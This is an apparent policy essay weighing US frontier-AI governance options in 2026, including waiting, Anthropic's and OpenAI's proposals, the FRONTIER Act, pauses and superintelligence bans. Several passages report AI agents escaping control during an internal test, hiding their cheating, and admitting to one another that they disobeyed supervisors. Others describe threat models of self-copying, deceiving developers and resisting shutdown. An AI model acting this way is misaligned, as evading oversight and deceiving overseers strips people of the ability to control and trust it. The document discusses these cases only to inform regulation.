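Passing the rule now looks worthwhile, since it gains $20 billion on average. But if waiting does no harm, it gains $28 billion more on average, because the government avoids paying $40 billion for a rule it turns out not to need. This extra $28 billion is the option value of waiting.

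Waiting can be the worse choice if people suffer irreversible harm in the meantime. In the last row, a real danger does $100 billion of permanent damage before the government learns of it, so the government would do better to act now. With these numbers, acting now is better once the harm exceeds about $93 billion. In general, waiting is better only when (1 − p)C is greater than pH, where p is the probability that the danger is real, C is the unrecoverable cost of the rule, and H is the permanent harm done during the wait if the danger is real.

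So option value can favour early regulation as easily as delay, depending on whether a missed danger or a mistaken rule would be harder to undo. In Arrow and Fisher's case, development was the irreversible step, so their theory favoured holding the developer back. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is also irreversible. Winter and Bullock emphasise how hard rules are to undo and give much less attention to what might happen while governments prepare.

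The permanence of the rule also matters. If the legislature could repeal a mistaken rule after society had lost only $5 billion, less than $12 billion of harm during the wait would be enough to justify acting now. Anyone who thinks legislatures can write rules they will later correct should therefore be much less patient than Winter and Bullock.

### The burden of audits

Winter and Bullock say their measures would impose only "negligible" burdens on AI companies. This is believable for the reporting requirements. The Biden administration proposed a rule under which, by their estimate, about five companies would each have sent the Commerce Department one email every few months. The email would have contained test results and security details that the companies presumably had anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes, but no affected company objected to the basic idea.

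Audits would take more work. Winter and Bullock want auditors to check whether a company follows its own safety policy and whether that policy is adequate. To check compliance, auditors would need internal records and probably some access to the models. To judge adequacy, they would need a standard. An audit that forced a company to rewrite a failing policy would in effect impose a substantive rule, while one the company could ignore would provide information but little protection.

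Winter and Bullock concede that audits burden companies more than reporting does. They call the burden of audits "fairly minimal" if the requirements are well designed and protect trade secrets, but give no figure. They add that some leading AI companies have asked for audits. This suggests that large developers can afford them, but it is poor evidence that small ones can.

The schedule probably matters more than the auditor's fee. A yearly review of a company's procedures need not delay anything, but an audit before every release could use up part of the few months in which, according to Ball, developers earn back much of the cost of training. When they announced the essay, Winter and Bullock made the more modest claim that safety and innovation sometimes conflict, but some policies improve safety without "significant costs" to innovation. Yearly audits of the largest developers could meet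 that standard, though it is much harder to call their costs negligible.

### Knowing when to act

The holder of a financial option can watch a market price and knows the expiry date. Dixit and Pindyck could also tell a firm, at least in principle, how valuable a project should become before the firm invests. Winter and Bullock offer no comparable rule for when governments should regulate. They would have governments act when it "becomes clear" that regulation is needed, perhaps because transformative AI is imminent and dire risks are appearing. But people who disagree about the danger today will also disagree about whether the need for regulation has become clear. In July Bullock conceded that he could not promise people would agree on when regulation becomes a national security imperative.

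One reader of AI Frontiers liked the way the framework separates building the capacity to act from deciding when to use it, but thought the decision was the harder problem. Another pointed to harms too small for anyone to notice, such as when an algorithm ranks a job applicant 47th instead of 12th or prices a loan 0.4% higher. Nobody sues over one such decision, and a million of them may never produce an event that prompts a government to act. The examples are hypothetical, but the criticism is fair. Winter and Bullock designed their strategy for dramatic dangers, and it offers little for gradual ones beyond better information.

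Winter and Bullock's essay partly answers this by recommending if-then commitments, but it doesn't propose a specific trigger. Without one, officials decide case by case, as the Commerce Department did when it suspended access to Anthropic's newest models in June. Observer's *Why Clarity, Not Control, Will Define the Global Race to Govern A.I* (2026) described this as "an agency's judgment call". It also reported that the episode had convinced Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that Washington needs a permanent body. He proposes starting with voluntary reviews of frontier models and making them a market requirement once the process has proved itself. That would set a condition for making oversight stricter, but the condition depends on how well the reviewers perform rather than how dangerous the models are.

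Even if everyone agreed that it was time to impose rules, the government might not be able to act. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills passed by Congress became law in 2023, and they warn against displacing state AI laws without replacing them. Congress's record is also a problem for their own plan, because an agency that found a serious danger might need a new statute before it could respond. They suggest that regulation could be "politically inevitable" by then, but it could still come too late.

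In the worked example, let q be the chance that the government uses its capacity in time when the danger is real. The spending is then worthwhile when p is greater than k/(qD). If q is only 10%, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.5% to 5%, but many people who worry about AI would still put the danger above 5%. So if there is no rule for acting, it makes much more sense to add triggers and legal powers while funding the agency than to refuse to fund it.

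A capable agency might also act when it should not. Bullock describes this worry as giving the government a hammer and hoping that it does not imagine nails. Suppose the agency has a 2% chance of imposing a needless restriction costing $100 billion if the danger is not real. Even if it always acts in time against real dangers, the threshold rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%.

Winter and Bullock reply that powers to collect information and test models are not easily abused, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. Clark doubts the first claim, because a motivated government tends to find a more forceful use for a power than its drafters had in mind. The second claim is weak in the case that worries them most, because White House oversight does not protect against abuse that the White House supports.

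### Whether the strategy suits industry

A strategy that avoids heavy rules and is funded mostly by taxpayers is convenient for AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, a May 2026 podcast interview with Bullock, includes a segment on this concern. Clark, who works for an AI company, agrees with every recommendation in the essay and says he has advocated many of them himself.

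Bullock openly expects companies to benefit. If rapid progress leads the public to demand regulation, he argues, companies may prefer a government capable of competent, targeted regulation. This is reasonable, since a policy is not bad merely because the regulated firms like it. But because they stand to benefit, their support is weak evidence that they would accept a binding order later, when the strategy would begin to cost them money.

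Some of Winter and Bullock's proposals would be less welcome. They want the law on civil damages reformed as soon as possible to give developers a stronger reason to prevent harm. Bullock also considers Gabriel Weil's liability proposals compatible with the strategy. Those include compulsory insurance, punitive damages and strict liability for certain harms, under which a developer pays even if it was not careless.

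Winter and Bullock also would not let the industry supervise itself. They think Ball is probably right that private governance should do at least as much as government rules, and they like the idea of independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check developers' safety measures. But a public office would have to license these bodies and remove bad ones, and companies that agreed on safety standards could not force a rival to follow them.

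Congress could fund part of this government capacity by charging frontier developers fees, much as the Food and Drug Administration charges drug companies fees that help fund its reviews of new medicines. The fees would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but an agency that depended on them would need some protection from the influence of the companies that paid them.

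## The case for binding rules now that can be stepped up later

In his June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei argues that preparation alone is no longer enough. He thinks governments should put binding duties on the largest developers now, but hold back the strictest controls until the dangers that would justify them are clearer.

In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, or might misbehave on its own in ways that threatened humanity. But it did not know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them, so he had mixed feelings about SB 1047. Transparency seemed better because companies' disclosures would supply the evidence for a narrower law later. Anthropic then supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and, in early 2026, Illinois's SB 315.

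Up to this point Amodei's position is close to Winter and Bullock's, and he too describes the early measures as ways to keep options open. Unlike them, he thinks the time to regulate has come. Mythos's hacking ability convinced him. He now compares frontier models to aircraft, which can kill many people if badly designed or operated, and wants rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Qualified outsiders would test each model above a compute threshold for its cyber abilities, its usefulness for biological weapons, the risk of losing control of it, and its ability to automate AI research in ways that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a release if the risks were unacceptable.

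He thinks a further stage may come, "perhaps relatively soon", when the most powerful systems look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. Governments might then need much more aggressive measures, but he doesn't think they should write them yet.

Mythos is good evidence for only one of the four kinds of test. Amodei's case for the other three rests on forecasts, which in 2024 he considered too weak a basis for detailed law. That weakness matters less here because a developer would lose some money and perhaps a few weeks if a test found nothing, and the government could block a model only if it did badly. Testing is also one of the few ways to find out whether the forecasts are right.

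A bigger problem with the aircraft comparison is that AI evaluators have no record like the decades of crashes that have taught aviation inspectors a great deal about how wings and engines fail. A legislature could give an AI regulator the FAA's powers in a single statute, but the regulator would need much longer to build up comparable knowledge.

### Anthropic's legislative proposal

Alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) published a legislative proposal called the *Advanced AI Framework*. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, but the financial test would exempt most small companies.

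Under Anthropic's proposal, a covered developer would publish a safety framework, follow it, and certify every year to a government agency that it had done so. When it released a significantly more capable model, it would publish a system card describing the model's abilities and test results. Every six months it would publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including any it used internally that were substantially riskier than the ones it sold. Anthropic presents these reports, and the outside evaluators who would check them, as additions to California and New York law.

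The risk reports should contain enough information for a member of the public to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who had all the company's information. Few companies in any industry publish that much about the dangers of their own products, though Anthropic would still let developers remove trade secrets and security details.

Each developer would have to start using an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreements with the company. Anthropic admits that a mature industry of such evaluators does not exist. It also worries that companies would seek out lenient ones, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases.

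The proposal is least definite about blocking models. Amodei's essay says the government should have the power to do this, while the proposal gives legislators several options and says they could start with a lighter version. An agency could act if a developer had not published the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if either the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

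The menu also includes limits on the agency. One would require it to go to court for every remedy, with a faster route for imminent dangers. Another would forbid it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Suppose a developer and its evaluator both consider a model safe, but government scientists have classified evidence that it is not. Under the second limit, the agency could act only by finding fault with the evaluator or the paperwork. Anthropic includes these limits to prevent political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which are reasonable fears. But a legislature that adopted all of them would give the agency much weaker power than Amodei's essay calls for.

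The proposal also differs from the FAA model in timing. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it. Anthropic would have developers engage evaluators "regularly", but would not require an evaluator to finish assessing a model before its release, so a developer could release a model and hear the evaluator's objections months later.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

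Anthropic would be among the first companies covered by these rules, and it stands to gain from some of them. It sells its models partly on their reputation for safety, so a law that made rivals match its spending on testing would remove a cost disadvantage. Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, reported for Reuters that the company was also preparing to go public when it published the proposal. The Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's newest models in June, so the company has an obvious interest in powers that courts can review.

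The financial thresholds weaken the objection that early rules favour large companies, and some parts of the proposal would cost Anthropic money. Compliance would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law, fines would rise with global revenue, and Congress could displace state AI safety laws only by passing a law at least as rigorous. These provisions are some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, although a company can safely support costs that it doesn't expect Congress to impose. Anthropic's interests are most likely to diverge from the public's on the menu of blocking powers, so legislators should be careful about taking the company's advice on it.

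### The rungs in state law and in Congress

State legislatures have already passed binding rules that could be strengthened later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most restrictive state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice had become law. The state laws are therefore easy to obey, but they changed the behaviour of the leading companies less than a list of their requirements suggests. Their main effect is to stop a company from quietly abandoning its promises.

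Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 as a foundation to build on. The company called the law's compute threshold an acceptable starting point that might miss some powerful models, and asked that regulators be able to update the rules.

The most detailed attempt to add stricter levels of regulation is the FRONTIER Act (2026), U.S. House bill H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It would replace state rules on the same subjects. The bill sorts developers into three tiers by size, and each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

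| Rung | Who it covers | Main duties | Start and maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents | 1 January 2026; $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar disclosure, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents | 1 January 2027; $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
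| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Disclosure and an independent audit | Passed in early 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Model reports on enactment, incident system within 180 days; $1 million per violation per day |
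| FRONTIER Act, large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; register; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months | For the framework, audit and registration, one year after enactment or 90 days after qualifying, whichever is later; $1 million per violation per day, or $10,000 a day for failing to register |
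| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Retain a licensed independent verification organization to judge whether safeguards are adequate | One year after the government licenses the first organization able to take on the work, or 90 days after qualifying, whichever is later; $1 million per violation per day |

The top tier has no fixed start date. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, but the bill sets no deadline for the first licence. If no organization qualified for a licence, the largest developers would never have to meet the heaviest duty. This avoids ordering companies to hire evaluators who do not exist, but a law could also avoid that by letting a government office do the evaluations until private evaluators were ready.

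Commerce would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and could make them stricter. But it could raise but not lower the thresholds that decide which developers the Act covers, which is a serious flaw in a law that is to be stepped up later. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another statute to cover those models.

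### How a growing developer would climb the tiers

Several years after the FRONTIER Act takes effect, when licensed verification organizations are available, a hypothetical start-up called Alder begins training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations. It has spent $600 million and earned nothing. Alder is now a frontier developer, so when it releases the model it must publish a report that covers matters such as the model's intended uses, its restrictions and any help from outside testers. The report must also include risk assessments that Alder made under its safety framework, but a developer of this size need not have a framework, so that part could be empty. If Alder loses control of the model, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

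Two years later, Alder's spending over the previous 36 months has reached $1.4 billion and its revenue $80 million. It has 90 days to publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor and register with the government, naming everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. The auditor checks whether Alder has followed its framework. Every three months, Alder also sends the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

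Then Alder grows very quickly. Over 36 months it has spent $12 billion but earned only $3 billion in revenue, so it stays in the middle tier even though its newest model may be the most capable in the world. It doesn't have to hire a verification organization until its 36-month revenue passes $5 billion, and then it again has 90 days to do so.

The verification organization would assess whether the expected benefits of Alder's models outweigh their catastrophic risks, and report at least every six months. Alder would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommended fixes, and the organization would then have seven days to say whether that response was adequate. The section on verification doesn't require Alder to carry out the fixes, though later regulations might. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of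 Commerce, who could issue an emergency order. A serious weakness that was not yet an imminent danger might lead only to a critical report.

The fines would also matter less as Alder grew. A year-long violation could cost up to $365 million, which would severely hurt the company in its second stage. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose less than 1% of that revenue to the same fine, though a court could also order it to comply. Anthropic's proposal to scale penalties with revenue would work better here.

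### Regulating companies instead of models

The FRONTIER tiers are a form of entity-based regulation, which places duties on a company because of its size or activities, regardless of what any one model can do. Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Banking law is similar in that supervisors examine a bank's overall controls and finances as well as the products it sells.

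Duties based on company size suit AI because much of the danger does not depend on releasing a model. Spies can steal a model that the company has never sold, and a model doing research inside the company can escape its controls. Both risks depend on how the company runs its computers and supervises its staff, which a test of a single model would probably miss. These duties also need less rewriting when developers change how they train models.

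Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, gave a more practical reason, saying that tying coverage to large investments would spare start-ups unnecessary red tape, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

But a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A small team could train a model with serious hacking abilities at low cost, and the FRONTIER Act's higher tiers would not cover it. Those tiers also require both high spending and high revenue, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report critical incidents but not give a regular account of its internal work. Anthropic's proposal would cover that laboratory because it requires high spending or high revenue, and Congress could fix most of the problem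 by changing "and" to "or" in the Act.

Both texts are hybrids that use computing power to determine which developers to consider and money to determine how much to require of them. A better hybrid would move a small developer into a higher tier if a test showed that its model was dangerous, though this would only catch models that someone had tested.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes adding requirements more gradually. Congress would first turn the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national standard, including yearly audits for large developers. It would also give CAISI, the federal testing office, a permanent legal basis, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Evaluation before release would become mandatory for the most capable models only once CAISI had enough expertise.

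CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded, so the public could see if a company ignored a serious warning. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI's plan is thus closer to Winter and Bullock's than to Amodei's. But unlike Anthropic's proposal, it would normally put evaluation before release. Combining OpenAI's timing with Anthropic's remedies would produce something much more like an FAA for AI than either company has proposed.

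The deadline is the requirement's weak point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that the requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. A developer in a hurry would therefore benefit if Congress underfunded CAISI. Without a deadline, though, an overworked office could hold up a harmless model for months. One compromise would let CAISI extend the deadline once if it published its reasons.

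The Institute for Security and Technology also questions OpenAI's plan to build an industry of private assessors from scratch. A government team might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine. The same objection applies to Anthropic's evaluators and to the verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act. Private assessors make more sense if the number of frontier developers grows, or if the government cannot pay enough to hire good testers.

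### Whether the June design was already late

Three months after his June essay, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he asked the industry to slow down. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The Hugging Face breach also alarmed him. It did little economic damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly behaved as OpenAI's, could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

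Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access an employee has, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei linked the plan to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

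Amodei did not ask for extra time in 2023, when campaigners called for a pause, because he thought the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so there was little to do with the time. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but governments could have used the time to train evaluators and set up a testing agency. The lack of both is now one of the main obstacles to his proposals.

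There is a good case that Amodei's step in September was the escalation he had planned. In June he had said that stronger measures might become necessary soon, and the Hugging Face breach came after that. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation that keeps his earlier proposals for risk assessments, testing and auditing, and adds embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement and pacing. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads these measures as a minimum that governments could build on.

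However, the breach also exposed a flaw in the June design. OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal test, so a power to block releases would not have stopped them. Under Anthropic's proposal, a loss of control was a critical safety incident only if it killed or injured someone. OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach only under a different category, which covered models that deceive their developer to get around its controls and so show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act, introduced days after the breach came to light, covers any loss of control but doesn't define the term.

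The timetable was too slow as well. If Congress had passed Anthropic's proposal on 10 June, the day Rozen reported it, developers would have had until 10 December to engage evaluators, five months after the breach. If the FRONTIER Act had become law on the day it was introduced and Commerce had taken its full 180 days to write the licensing rules, the top tier could not have begun before January 2028, but the period that worried Amodei in September ends in September 2027. He had conceded in June that the early policy responses were at least a year behind the technology, and his own proposal was also behind.

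The November principles would apply controls earlier. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, developers would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The gap between 14 days and 60 shows how little even a willing company will do without a law, partly because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals.

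Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people dismissed the September essay as marketing before the share sale. This seems too cynical, because delaying the next model hurts a company that depends on selling new ones. But the news did Anthropic's investors no obvious harm. Parekh, citing Reuters, reported that the shares were up about 8% in early trading.

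Amodei's September position is best understood as an escalation he had foreseen in general terms. It became necessary partly because the June design focused on release, while the next danger came from inside a laboratory. Nobody can say for certain whether he followed his plan, because the June essay gave no measurable condition for moving to the next stage. It referred to systems that resemble nuclear material, but two reasonable officials could disagree about whether a particular model fits that description.

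According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also accepts that legislation takes time, so he wants companies to set standards together in parallel. This is sensible as a stopgap, but slow legislation also makes it harder for governments to step up binding rules when they need to. If each stricter set of rules requires a new statute, supporters have to win the same political fight in Congress every time the danger grows. A first statute could avoid this by including the heavier duties from the start and specifying the test results or incidents that would bring them into force.

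## The case for restricting development until safety is shown

A law with heavier duties built in from the start would still let developers continue until a test or an incident gave a reason to stop them. Some researchers and legislators would reverse this order for the gravest risks, applying the strictest rule first and relaxing it once someone had shown that the next step was safe.

The case for restriction starts with harms that nobody can undo. A government can order a recall of faulty cars, but it could not recall powerful AI systems that people had permanently lost control of. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes how this might happen. Autonomous systems could copy themselves across the world's servers, as computer worms do, and plant flaws in the software behind banks, armies and governments. The paper adds that people took decades to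 acknowledge and confront climate change, and that for AI this could be too long.

A staged rule needs a warning serious enough to trigger the next stage but mild enough to survive. With an extinction-level danger, the first clear evidence may be the catastrophe itself. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), written for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, argues that waiting for such a risk to materialise defeats the purpose of having a rule. Miotti, who works for the campaign group Control AI, was criticising companies' voluntary safety policies, which let development continue until auditors find that a model already has a dangerous ability. Auditors don't have the complete list of dangerous abilities, or the reliable tests for each, that they would need to do this.

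This argument is more convincing for some dangers than for others. The Hugging Face breach was a clear warning, and people could survive it. The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). An engineered pandemic might give no warning, because the first successful attack could itself be the disaster.

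### Getting used to risk

People who favour restriction also worry that each harmless step makes the next one seem acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this pattern behind the Challenger disaster, where NASA's engineers had come to treat gas damage to the rubber seals as normal.

In 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) later included that passage in a draft bill. Miotti wanted to forbid private companies to train any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, which he described as around the size of ChatGPT. California's transparency law now requires disclosures from developers starting at 10²⁶ calculations, 100 times the limit Miotti proposed.

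But people may have learned that models of that size were less dangerous than campaigners feared. Whether they learned this or just grew complacent depends on how strongly a harmless step suggests that the next one will be safe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that trying to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) is "comparable to playing Russian roulette". If nobody spins the cylinder between turns, the chance of a shot rises from one in six on the first pull to one in three on the fourth, while a player who judges the risk by past pulls feels safer after each empty chamber.

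The Russian roulette analogy assumes the gun is loaded. If there is only a 10% chance of that, the risk is about 1.7% on the first pull and 1.8% on the fourth, so the player learns almost nothing about the fourth pull from three safe ones. Similarly, a run of harmless models is good evidence about similar models but poor evidence about one that crosses some unknown threshold. The argument is a good reason to ask for new proof of safety at each step, but it does not show that the next step is dangerous.

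### Licensing with the burden of proof on the developer

The mildest version of this position would let a developer go ahead with a powerful system once it had convinced a regulator that the risks were acceptable. Bengio and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer because tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. They also doubt that governments can quickly build enough expertise to find every danger themselves.

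The developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument that identifies the hazards, describes the safeguards and makes claims that evidence could prove false. Companies already do this in aviation and medical devices. For a model with serious hacking abilities, the developer might claim that no customer could use it to attack a real network, and support this with test results and details of its monitoring. It would also have to estimate what could happen if the monitoring failed. Officials would set the acceptable level of risk, check the argument with their own experts and outside auditors, and hold the developer liable if its claims turned out false.

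Bengio and colleagues think people who disagree about the future of AI could still accept this approach, because a developer can more easily show that a system is safe when its abilities are limited. If AI stopped improving, the burden on developers would stay light.

Miotti would require proof earlier, before a company trained a model above a certain size. A developer might have to show that its model could not deceive people on its own, or that getting around the safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. He concedes that AI experts do not know how to show this kind of safety.

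Miotti suggests borrowing from nuclear regulation. In 1986 the US regulator set a goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of fatal cancer from other causes. Miotti inaccurately describes this as a 0.1% limit on the chance that a reactor raises its neighbours' cancer risk. Reactor engineers can estimate such numbers from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data for AI. Until someone does, a strict licensing law would work much like a ban, and a lenient one might reward whichever company wrote the most persuasive document.

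### A conditional pause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. It would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. A licensing system would then replace the pause. Developers would have to submit plans before building a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

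The pause would end once the government was ready to judge whether advanced AI was safe, even if nobody had shown that it was. Sanders has also proposed a condition that is much harder to meet. His March bill would have halted the construction of data centres until Congress passed a law expressly ending the halt, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The draft also quoted a call from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". Scientists might take decades to reach that consensus, or might never reach it.

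The September bill's condition is easier to meet, perhaps too easy. A president who disliked the pause could end it by quickly setting up the department and having it issue weak rules, while one who wanted to stop AI could prolong the pause by leaving the department half-staffed for years. The bill would make every covered developer wait, whereas OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release a model if the government missed its deadline.

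The advocacy group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development. AP reported that in December 2026 the group launched a campaign costing at least a million dollars and modeled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, believes a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good legislation, but Congress would have to pass the pause first. A moratorium is quicker to draft than a licensing system, though companies would fight it at least as hard.

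The original freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983. Neither country froze its arsenal, though the movement may have helped push President Reagan towards arms control. This precedent suggests that a similar campaign is more likely to change the politics of AI than to halt its development.

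Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the Sanders–Casar bill, is planning a narrower pause. According to Crowell & Moring, his Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place.

### A ban on superintelligence

Bills in both the United States and Britain would ban superintelligent AI, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). The first difficulty is defining it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary of their plan, includes any system with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Their 23 September press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it more narrowly, as AI that "exceeds" human performance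 "across most domains". Both versions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

The earlier wording might have made existing products illegal. Miotti notes that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on the verbal part of the SAT, so a prosecutor could have argued that even a 2023 model matched people across a broad range of tasks. The later wording is better, but people would still dispute which domains count and whether to compare the model with an average person or an expert.

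Roll Call reported that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Crowell & Moring says the bill defines superintelligence itself by similar abilities, such as breaking into secured systems and resisting shutdown, which doesn't match the sponsors' account. Some current models can already deceive people or break into computers, so a literal reading might cover many of today's most advanced models. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, but Miotti wrote that no company had a safeguard that could provably remove them. A company that violated the bans would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

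Unlike the bill, Miotti's own plan includes a way to develop more powerful systems. He would reserve the most advanced research for a single international body, the Multinational AGI Consortium, working in secure facilities. It could build more powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that they could do so safely. This would preserve the chance of enormous benefits but give one institution a monopoly on what might be the most powerful technology ever made. Miotti presents the consortium as a form of democratic oversight, though he also wants China, which is not a democracy, to join.

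### Weak and strong precaution

Critics often dismiss all these proposals as applications of the precautionary principle, but the principle has weaker and stronger forms. Under the best-known weak version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong version, which Winter and Bullock reject, requires proof of safety first. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that, applied consistently, the strong version would forbid nearly everything, including precautions, because they carry risks too.

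Justifying the Sanders–Casar pause requires only the weak version, plus a judgment that the time gained is worth the delay. Because the pause could be lifted, it also preserves some ability to change course.

Licensing, like the strong version of the precautionary principle, puts the burden of proof on developers. But Bengio and colleagues would apply that burden mainly to the few most powerful systems, and would ask developers to show that the risk is acceptable rather than prove that a system is harmless. Sunstein's objection is weak against such a rule, since aircraft makers have long worked under similar ones. It is stronger against Miotti's proposal, which would require a proof that he admits nobody yet knows how to provide.

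The permanent ban goes further than even the strong version, which would allow an activity once its supporters had proved it safe. Under the bill, a company with such a proof would still need Congress to change the law. Supporters of the ban therefore have to argue that no proof could be good enough, or that people should not build machines more capable than themselves even if they can do it safely. The second argument is a respectable moral view, but it doesn't depend on uncertainty about the risk.

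### Development abroad and lost benefits

A halt in the United States might move development to other countries. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar said some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He calls for agreements like those of the Cold War in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. The bill would direct the government to pursue such agreements and to use policies such as export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

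A better reply is that Americans gain nothing by building superintelligence first if nobody can control it. This argument is much less persuasive for hacking or military planning, where an imperfect model could still give a country a real advantage. A unilateral pause would also reduce the danger only while the American lead lasted.

Miotti expected one major country to act alone and the others to follow. He expected most major AI powers to sign a treaty within a year of the 2023 summit, but three years later there is no such treaty. Khanna has asked for a more modest agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which seems more attainable.

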